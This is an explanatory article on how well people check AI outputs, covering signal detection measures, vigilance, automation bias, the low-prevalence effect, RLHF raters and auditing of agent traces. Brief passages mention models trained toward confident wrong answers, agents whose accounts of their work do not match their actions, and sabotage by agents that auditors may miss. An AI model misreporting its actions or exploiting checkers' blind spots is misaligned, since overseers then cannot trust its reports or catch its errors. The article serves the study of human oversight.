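# How well people can check AI outputs, and how outputs can be made easier to check

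## What a check is and how to measure whether it works

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers, summaries, plans and computer code. AI agents built on them also run commands, edit files and send messages. Some of this output is wrong, and the usual safeguard is a person, here called the checker, who looks at it and decides whether it is correct or acceptable. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), machine learning and AI safety have measured how well checkers do this, and have tried to help them do it better by changing the output, the model or the checker's tools.

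Checks happen in four places:

- During training, paid raters judge a model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to change the model.
- In use, someone who asked a question has to decide whether to rely on the answer, as when a lawyer looks up whether a cited case exists.
- Before an agent acts, a person approves or refuses the step it proposes, say deleting a folder or sending a payment.
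- Afterwards, an auditor reads the record of what an agent did (its trace) and looks for mistakes or misconduct.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human judgement is critical at every stage of making AI systems behave as people want, from curating training data to overseeing agents at work. It also argues that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgements. The damage from a missed error depends on where it happens. A rater's mistake becomes part of what the model learns. If an overseer mistakenly approves an agent's action, it may be impossible to undo. If an auditor misses something, someone else can still check the record.

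### Ratings as training, and scalable oversight

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. For many tasks no program can compute the score, so developers get it from people. Raters usually see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then uses it to score the many answers that the main model produces in training. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model also reproduces the raters' mistakes, especially those that most raters share, because random slips partly cancel out over many ratings. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the model towards confident wrong answers. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute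 (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of raters' mistakes.

Scalable oversight is meant for cases where raters cannot judge the work well, or cannot do so at a reasonable price. AISI gives the example of human judges who cannot tell from reading code whether it will run. The aim is to replace a hard judgement with an easier one that people can make reliably. Another AI model might point out possible faults to the rater, or two strong models might argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Most of these proposals still leave the final decision to a person, so they work only if that person can answer the easier question correctly. They also assume that the output's quality can be known in principle, even if nobody involved can see it yet.

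### Checking as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes an observer who must say whether a faint signal is present, such as a radar operator looking for an aircraft. In checking, the signal is an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the theory as a way to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise treat monitoring as a detection task. There are four possible outcomes:

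| | Checker flags the output | Checker accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are wrong.

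To fill in this table, experimenters need to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI model had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. The model's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. A hit rate from such an experiment applies to ordinary use only if natural errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. Langer and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfairness.

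Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and the checker has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 35 errors, misses 15 and wrongly flags 95 correct outputs. Only 35 of its 130 flags (27%) are right. Its verdict is correct on 890 of the 1,000 outputs, an accuracy of 89%, while accepting every output without reading it would be 95% accurate.

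So accuracy is a poor measure of a checker when most outputs are fine. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) also note that if a model is right 90% of the time, a checker who accepts every answer scores 90%. Their balanced score gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones.

Prevalence also changes how likely a flag is to be right, even if the checker's two rates stay the same. If 300 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same checker would raise 280 flags, and 75% of them would be right. If 10 of 10,000 outputs were wrong, the checker would catch 7 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. AISI expects people who audit AI agents to face something closer to the second case, since nearly all the records they review may be fine.

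### Suspicion and discernment

A checker can catch more errors just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory therefore measures skill and the tendency to object separately, as sensitivity and response bias.

The model behind them treats the checker's impression of how wrong an output looks as a number. This number averages 0 for correct outputs and d′ (read "d-prime") for wrong ones, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The checker flags every output whose number is above some threshold t. Sensitivity is d′, the distance between the two averages. When d′ is 0, the checker cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

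Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate are enough to recover d′. Write z(p) for the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.7) ≈ 0.52 and z(0.1) ≈ −1.28. Under the model, z(hit rate) = d′ − t and z(false-alarm rate) = −t. Subtracting removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

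For the checker with rates of 70% and 10%, d′ = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8. A common measure of response bias is the criterion c, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here c ≈ 0.38. A positive value means reluctance to flag, and a negative value means readiness to flag. (Papers differ on the sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people taking advice from an AI, a negative c means a tendency to accept the advice.)

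If this checker is told to be stricter but is given no better way to spot errors, and d′ stays at 1.8, raising the hit rate to 90% also raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. The checker then catches 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 285 correct outputs. If the checker instead got better at telling errors from correct outputs, the hit rate could rise to 90% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. The checker would still catch 45 errors but would wrongly flag only 95 correct outputs, and d′ would be about 2.6. Someone who counted only the errors caught would rate the two changes as equally good.

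A warning that "AI can make mistakes" therefore helps little, because it contains no information about which outputs are wrong. Unless it makes people look harder, it can only change their threshold for judging an output wrong.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how far bias can move while sensitivity hardly does. One group of participants could consult the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm judged most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written by an LLM, which the researchers had prompted to justify the answer. The published averages for accuracy and acceptance, with 30% of answers wrong, imply the following:

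| Supporting information | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| LLM explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

People with the LLM explanation caught far fewer errors than people with the article, but raised almost no false alarms. Overall accuracy was 86% with the article and 81% with the explanation, and did not differ significantly among the three groups. The d′ values are unreliable because they come from group averages and a false-alarm rate as low as 2%, so the differences between 1.8 and 2.0 mean little. The shift in c is much too large to dismiss for those reasons. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns more generally that two AI systems can leave their users with equal performance but quite different thresholds for accepting evidence.

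A checker's threshold can also shift towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how detailed an account of the work came with each recommendation. When the reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, adding a detailed account raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60% and cut accuracy from 80% to 70%, while d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. The LLMs had become readier to reject recommendations, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. Two of the five barely changed, and the review that exposed the error was always on the page. We shouldn't expect people to shift the same way, and the human participants given LLM explanations shifted towards acceptance.

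The formula doesn't give a usable result when the hit rate is 100% or the false-alarm rate is 0%, because z is then infinite. One standard correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies it to people sorting images into hazardous and safe. With this correction, a checker who catches all 20 planted errors gets a hit rate of 97.5%. In small experiments with near-perfect detection, d′ therefore depends partly on how many items the experimenter used.

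### Errors that get through

For someone who relies on the outputs, the number that matters is how many errors survive the check:

undetected errors = error rate × miss rate

In the 1,000-output example this is 5% × 30% = 1.5%, the 15 errors that the checker missed. As a share of the 870 accepted outputs, it is 1.7%. The formula assumes that somebody checks every output. If the checker looks at a random half, they catch only about 17 or 18 errors, and 3.25% of all 1,000 outputs are undetected errors.

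A better model has a lower error rate, but the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. Checkers missed 30% of the old version's errors, so the rate of undetected errors was 1.5%. If they miss 50% of the new version's errors, that rate falls to 1.25%, but if they miss 70%, it rises to 1.75%. Halving the error rate reduces undetected errors only if the miss rate less than doubles, which here means staying below 60%.

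Help for the checker can fail in the same hidden way, by making people more likely to be wrong where the model is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items with known answers, covering factual questions, bias, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe agent plans. Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Without AI help, groups of three raters deciding by vote were also wrong on 63% of those, so the model and the raters were both wrong on about 22% of all items. When raters saw up to three of the model's candidate answers, with short reasons, they were wrong on 79% of the items the model got wrong, which raised the share that both got wrong to about 28%.

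Rater accuracy over all items was about the same without the candidate answers (62.5%) as with them (61.7%), because raters who saw them did better on the items the model got right and worse on the items it got wrong. Anyone who measured only average accuracy would have concluded that the help made roughly no difference. Raters answered the questions themselves instead of judging the model's answers, so how often they were wrong when the model was wrong is only a rough measure of how often they would miss its errors. Shi and colleagues also collected the conditions in separate studies, with no record of random assignment, so they do not claim that the help caused the difference.

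### The cost of checking

Checks take time, and the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. The expected cost of handling one output is roughly

cost of checking time + (error rate × miss rate × harm of a miss) + (share correct × false-alarm rate × harm of a false alarm)

At two minutes per output, checking the 1,000 outputs takes about 33 hours, or 57 minutes for each of the 35 errors caught. The check also causes 95 false alarms, so even ignoring the time, it beats accepting everything only if a miss does more than about 2.7 times the harm of a false alarm (95 divided by 35). A wrong drug dose obviously meets that condition, but a typo in an internal memo may well not.

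The same reasoning fixes how suspicious a checker ought to be. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from the prevalence, the observer's sensitivity and the ratio of costs and benefits. When correct decisions cost nothing, the rule comes down to flagging an output if the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by more than

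(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)

If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, a checker should object only when the evidence favours "wrong" by more than 19 to 1. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, any evidence that tips towards "wrong" is enough. A checker who rarely objects may therefore be responding correctly to how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, and there is no single correct level of suspicion to train people towards. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for their own LLM checkers and with half of the items wrong, adding a detailed account of the work prevents about 7 misses per 1,000 items but causes about 105 extra false alarms. Adding the account is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

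The time saved by a faster check may not make up for the extra errors people miss. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a correct judgement took 46 seconds on average with the full article, 33 with the retrieved paragraphs and 25 with the LLM explanation. Over 100 answers, using the explanation instead of the article saves a little over half an hour. But people miss about 18 errors with the explanation, compared with 8 with the article, though they raise about five fewer false alarms. With the retrieved paragraphs, they were faster than with the article and missed about 6 errors, but raised more false alarms. Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on what the dataset is for, which the experiment did not specify.

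### Accuracy, trust and faithfulness

Checkability is how accurately and easily a given checker can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. It depends on the checker as well as the output, since a proof that a mathematician can verify in a minute may be impossible for other people to follow. People often confuse checkability with other qualities of AI systems.

A model can be accurate 99% of the time and give no sign of which answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the most accurate models tended to be among the worst at helping readers of their reasoning tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the raters were LLMs, with a study of 19 students as a check on the method, so the finding is less certain for people. Still, scoring models on accuracy does not reward them for making wrong answers easier to spot.

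Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is the act of accepting or rejecting its outputs. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the AI's answers were equally good in all three groups. Yet people who saw LLM explanations rated their trust in the answers at 5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 for people with the article, and they caught the fewest errors. They were also about as sure of their verdicts as the other two groups, so their confidence gave them no sign that they were missing more errors. A designer who chose the most trusted of the three tools would have picked the worst one for finding errors.

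People can like an output without having checked it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical, which is a particular problem for RLHF because it relies on raters' preferences. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on vague tasks that are hard to supervise.

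A justification is the visible reasoning or evidence that comes with an answer, and it is faithful if it reports how the model really reached that answer. An unfaithful justification can still be easy to check. For example, a model might guess the solution to an equation and then write out a clean derivation, and a reader who verifies each line has good grounds to accept the result. Some faithful justifications are nearly useless to a checker, such as "I remembered this from my training data", which may be true but gives the checker nothing to test. Faithfulness therefore often doesn't matter to a person deciding whether an answer is right. It does matter to an auditor, who needs to know what the agent did. Chen and colleagues note that an agent's account of its work need not be an accurate log of its actions, so an auditor who finds every step of the account in order may still have learned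 little about the actions.

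## Why people miss errors: attention and reliance on the machine

Checkers miss errors for two broad reasons. Sometimes they don't properly look at the part of the output that is wrong, because their attention has faded or gone elsewhere. At other times they look at it, or could easily have looked, but accept the machine's answer. Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed, mostly in radar operators, X-ray screeners and people in flight simulators. Much of their debate is about whether these people become less able to tell targets from non-targets or only less willing to report them.

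### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators on submarine patrol missed more U-boats the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He simulated the job in a laboratory with what he called the clock test and published the results in 1948. A hand moved round a blank white dial in regular steps, and for two hours the observer had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by tank crews and similar teams, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Many later experiments found the same decline, now called the vigilance decrement, and it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

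Hit rates can fall because observers become less able to detect targets (lower sensitivity) or because they become stricter about what to report. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes vigilance researchers for still relying largely on single measures such as hit rate, which hide response bias. Where researchers did count false alarms, these often fell along with the hits, which is consistent with stricter reporting. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of dispute over the two explanations. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that a stricter criterion almost always explained part of the decline and frequently explained all of it. When sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%. By contrast, a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity usually dropped during the watch, with an average effect size of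 0.71 across 138 experimental conditions.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that some of this loss may come from how sensitivity is calculated. Suppose an observer catches 90% of signals early in a session and 79% late in it, and raises no false alarms on 200 harmless items in either half. The standard correction for zero rates puts the false-alarm rate at 0.25% both times, so calculated sensitivity (d′) falls from about 4.1 to 3.6. But the observer may only have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. The false-alarm rate would then have fallen too, but it was already too low to measure. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals, and added the names of other creatures to draw more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these tempting wrong words, the shift in criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity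 disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but don't think it justifies concluding that sensitivity never falls.

Observers can also stop paying attention for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall, and the formulas give a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies that separate these lapses from the other two causes by measuring detection at many signal strengths. The studies consistently found lapses and a stricter criterion, but did not consistently find a loss of sensitivity. A checker whose criterion has become too strict still sees the errors and may respond to a change in instructions or payoffs, while one whose attention has lapsed needs a break.

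### Rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in artificial baggage images and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect when people search for letters, read mammograms or look for driving hazards.

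The best evidence on the cause of the low-prevalence effect is a meta-analysis from July 2026. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a target prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one. Their criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, differed by 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by only 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion no less reliably than novices. The 1.80 estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had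 usable data. But even the prediction interval, which allows for differences between studies, includes only shifts toward greater reluctance.

According to one leading account, searchers set one threshold for how much evidence they need before they call something a target, and another for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence. They can also get into the habit of answering "absent" quickly, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives as a partial explanation. In a newer experiment, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared prevalences of 10% and 50% in 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If that holds up, inattention explains part of what older studies interpreted as searchers demanding more evidence.

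Some of the shift is also what a sensible checker should do. Take a checker with a d′ of 3 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Under the signal detection model, the best threshold gives these rates:

| Prevalence | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, someone who misses only 30% of errors at a prevalence of 1% is already acting as if a miss were about five times as bad as a false alarm. That is too cautious for typos, but a missed cancer or a missed act of sabotage by an AI agent is probably far more than five times as bad as a false alarm, so the natural shift does real damage in those cases.

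### Machines that usually work

When a machine is reliable, its errors are rare and people have a reason to turn their attention elsewhere. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people without flying experience run a flight simulation. Participants kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied.

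It made little difference whether the steady automation was good or mediocre, so consistency mattered more than the error rate in this experiment. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the failures. The faults were therefore visible enough, but busy people had stopped looking at the gauges, which researchers call complacency. Someone who uses a chatbot at work is usually busy too, since they asked it for help so they could get on with something else.

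### Taking the machine's word

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed it in 80 students doing another simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right most of the time, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. All participants also had gauges that showed what was actually happening, and they knew these gauges were fully reliable.

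Students using the aid made two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. On the six events that the aid did not flag, students without the aid responded correctly about 97% of the time, and students with it about 59%. A commission error is following the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Students did this on about 65% of the occasions when the aid gave wrong advice, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting it were more reliable.

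In signal detection terms, a machine's advice can change a checker's threshold for accepting an output or their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The checker may still gather all the evidence but treat the machine's answer as a further reason to accept. If every output comes with the same implied endorsement, this only moves the threshold towards acceptance. The checker may instead gather less evidence because the answer is already there, which lowers sensitivity. The omission errors look like a loss of sensitivity, because anyone who read the gauges would have known what to do. The commission errors could be either, since the counts don't separate people who looked at the gauges and discounted them from people who didn't look.

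Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap, with attention central to each. They found both in experts and novices, and concluded that neither simple practice nor instructions prevent them. They also described people who followed wrong advice after looking at information that contradicted it, apparently without taking it in. Requiring people to open the evidence therefore does not guarantee that they will use it.

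The effect is smaller in some real settings than in Skitka's simulator. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them on software that advises doctors. From the few studies whose results could be pooled, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26% compared with no advice. At that rate, a doctor who alone would make the wrong decision in 20% of cases where the software is wrong would do so in about 25% after seeing its advice. The software can still improve decisions overall if its advice is usually good.

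### When the combination beats its better half

If people caught the machine's errors and left its correct answers alone, a person working with an AI system would outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as a more demanding goal than error detection, because the overseer must also avoid spoiling good outputs. In their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested how often synergy occurs, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023.

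People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The combination showed losses on tasks that asked for a decision and a small gain on tasks that asked people to create something, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero and came from about a tenth of the data.

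A little arithmetic shows why it is hard to improve on a good system. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of items, and suppose generously that whenever a checker flags a wrong answer they replace it with the right one, while flagging a right answer spoils it. The accuracy of the combination is then

90% + (10% × hit rate) − (90% × false-alarm rate)

A checker with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% breaks even when the AI is about 88% accurate. To break even when the AI is 90% accurate, a checker has to catch errors at nine times the rate at which they object to correct answers. At 99% accuracy, the factor is 99.

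The experiments in the meta-analysis are older than today's models, and many involved classifying things with a purpose-built system. As models improve, the AI alone outperforms the person alone on more tasks, and this is the kind of task on which combining the two did badly. Still, a checker who slightly lowers average accuracy may be well worth having if they catch the disastrous errors.

### What ordinary users do

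Participants in laboratory studies check AI output because the experimenter tells them to. To learn what people do without that instruction, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Most respondents (70%) believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and users and non-users were about equally aware of this.

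Survey respondents answered an open question about whether, why and how they check the results. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, while 24% said they check rarely or never. Some checked because the AI had misled them before, for instance with references that didn't exist. Others checked because the topic mattered, the task was for work, or a mistake would embarrass them. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know.

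The most common method was to compare the answer with other sources, which 25% mentioned. They mostly searched the web, sometimes followed links the AI had supplied, and occasionally consulted a second AI tool or a human expert. The real share may be higher, because nobody was prompted with a list of methods. People who didn't check often said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose ("I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote).

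The survey recorded what people said they did, not whether their checks found errors, and people may overstate how careful they are. Their answers still help show what prompts a check. Kelley and colleagues worry about users who check only when something looks suspicious, because an answer whose errors are all hard to notice will never prompt them to search. If 40% of wrong answers look suspicious and a search exposes the error in 90% of those, the user catches 36% of wrong answers, and even a perfect search would catch only 40%. Some respondents had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool, much as the flight-simulator participants left steady automation unmonitored.

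The survey also asked respondents to mark words they liked or found helpful in sample notices. They preferred reminders to verify results over statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to verify results or which topics AI gets wrong most often, which a general warning doesn't cover. The exercise measured what people liked, so it doesn't show that these reminders would help them check better.

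### Radar screens and written text

The older research may not apply to chatbots. Mackworth's signal was over in a moment, while a paragraph or a line of code stays on the screen, so readers can set their own pace, go back and look things up. The errors also differ, since a false claim may look just like a true one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas experts who screen radiology images can look for as long as they like. Klein and Feltmate also warn against applying laboratory results to situations that don't resemble the experiments.

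The objection is fairly strong against any precise forecast of how a code reviewer's performance will fall over time. Even in the laboratory, more complicated monitoring tasks gave conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one study with three displays in which performance began to fall from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, it hardly fell over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. It is plausible that a reviewer tires after half an hour, but Mackworth's curve is poor evidence for it.

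Rarity is harder to rule out as a cause of missed errors. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, appears even with images that stay in view, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable sign that time limits changed it. However, some tasks closer to judging text show the effect only when people learn after each item whether they were right. This was true of matching unfamiliar faces, watching for road hazards and looking for cancerous blood cells. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count borderline cases as members of a category as it became rarer. A rater asked to flag harmful answers without feedback might therefore flag more harmless ones as the model improves and harmful answers become rarer. That is an extrapolation from much simpler stimuli, but it would be easy to test.

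The language-model experiments described earlier are better evidence about reliance than about attention. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the wrong answers stayed on the screen, yet people missed far more of them with an LLM's explanation than with the full article. When raters in the study by Shi and colleagues saw the model's candidate answers, they also did worse on the items it had got wrong. But about a third of the items in each study were wrong, so neither study can show what happens when errors are rare. One of the open research questions AISI lists is how to help auditors when nearly all the material they check is fine.

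### What helps, and what only makes people stricter

Breaks are the simplest remedy. In Mackworth's work, a telephone call or a half-hour rest reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a version of the clock test in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. People in that study also responded to flashes of light. When they responded quickly, they detected the most signals and made the fewest false reports, a sign of better discernment. Rotating checkers between jobs should help for the same reason, though a fresh checker will still encounter errors only rarely.

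Airports plant targets for screeners to find, using software called threat image projection. It inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught them. This makes targets more common. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, each percentage point of difference in prevalence went with a shift about 0.05 standard deviations larger in people's criterion, which measures how reluctant they are to report a target. If the relation is causal, raising prevalence from 2% to 12% might reduce that reluctance by roughly half a standard deviation.

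However, the gain seems to come mostly from people being more willing to flag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets, with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having each scan screened twice. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which revisits the idea, describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn.

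Planted errors also show how good the checkers are. An organisation whose AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs could add 50 outputs with known errors, which would increase the reading by about 5%. If checkers catch 35 of the 50, their hit rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. Without the planted errors, the organisation would not know how many errors its checkers had missed. With AI text, the estimate may well be too high, because someone has to write the planted errors, and they may be less plausible than the model's own and so easier to spot.

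Feedback has opposite effects in different settings. It helped Mackworth's observers keep up their performance. In searches for rare targets, feedback after every item increased the shift towards answering "absent" by almost one standard deviation compared with no feedback, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Researchers have reversed the shift by exaggerating people's misses. In a mammogram task described by Caruso and colleagues, this made people too ready to report cancer. How readily people report a target depends on what they believe about their errors, even if those beliefs are false, but an employer is unlikely to be able to deceive checkers for long. Feedback summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect in either direction, though this evidence comes from a single publication.

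Incentives probably affect the criterion too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards diminish the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the same for intrinsic motivation. A bonus for each error found makes it worth flagging doubtful cases, so people should catch more errors even if they are no better at telling errors from correct outputs. The bonus improves that ability only if they also search longer or look things up. Paying for errors found and deducting money for false alarms would at least set the criterion where the employer wants it.

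Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. One design showed the AI's suggestion only after participants had answered, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Participants using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply got the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

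People become more discerning only if they reject more of the wrong suggestions while still accepting the correct ones. Having them answer before they see the machine's suggestion seems most likely to achieve this, because their own answer is evidence gathered without the machine's influence, and a disagreement between the two shows where to check more carefully. A delay or an extra click adds no evidence unless the person uses the time to find some, and people who face repeated approval prompts may learn to click through them.

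People who answer before seeing the AI's answer may cling to a wrong first answer when the AI is right. They also lose most of the time the AI would have saved, because they do the whole task themselves. People who can't solve the problem can only guess, and if their guess differs from the AI's answer, they have very little evidence about which is wrong.

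## Judging work beyond the checker's own expertise

People who can't solve a problem can sometimes still tell whether a solution is right. Plans for supervising very capable AI systems rely on this, because people would have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves. How much easier it is to check a solution than to produce one varies enormously between tasks, and for some tasks checking may be just as hard.

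### When checking is easier

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand is tedious, but checking the answer by multiplying 83 by 97 is easy. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. Most computer scientists suspect that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

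In cases like these, the checker doesn't need to trust the solver or know how the solver found the answer. Mathematical proofs are similar in principle, because each line should follow from earlier ones. Computer code is also similar, up to a point, if it has good tests.

A claim is often easier to check than its opposite. A tester who finds a bug can show the input that triggers it, but one who says there are no bugs has no similar evidence, so a checker who wanted to be sure would have to repeat the search.

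### Where the advantage shrinks

Omissions are hard to check for the same reason. A reader can compare each sentence of a contract summary with the contract, but will only notice a missing penalty clause by reading the full contract. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's press release about one mathematical result seemed to ignore recent work on the problem. According to one mathematician, two earlier papers showed that people had not reached a stalemate. Checking every line of OpenAI's proof would not have revealed that earlier work.

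Other claims depend on facts outside the output. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an OpenAI manager's announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. The claim that the solutions were new was false, but only someone who knew the literature could have seen that.

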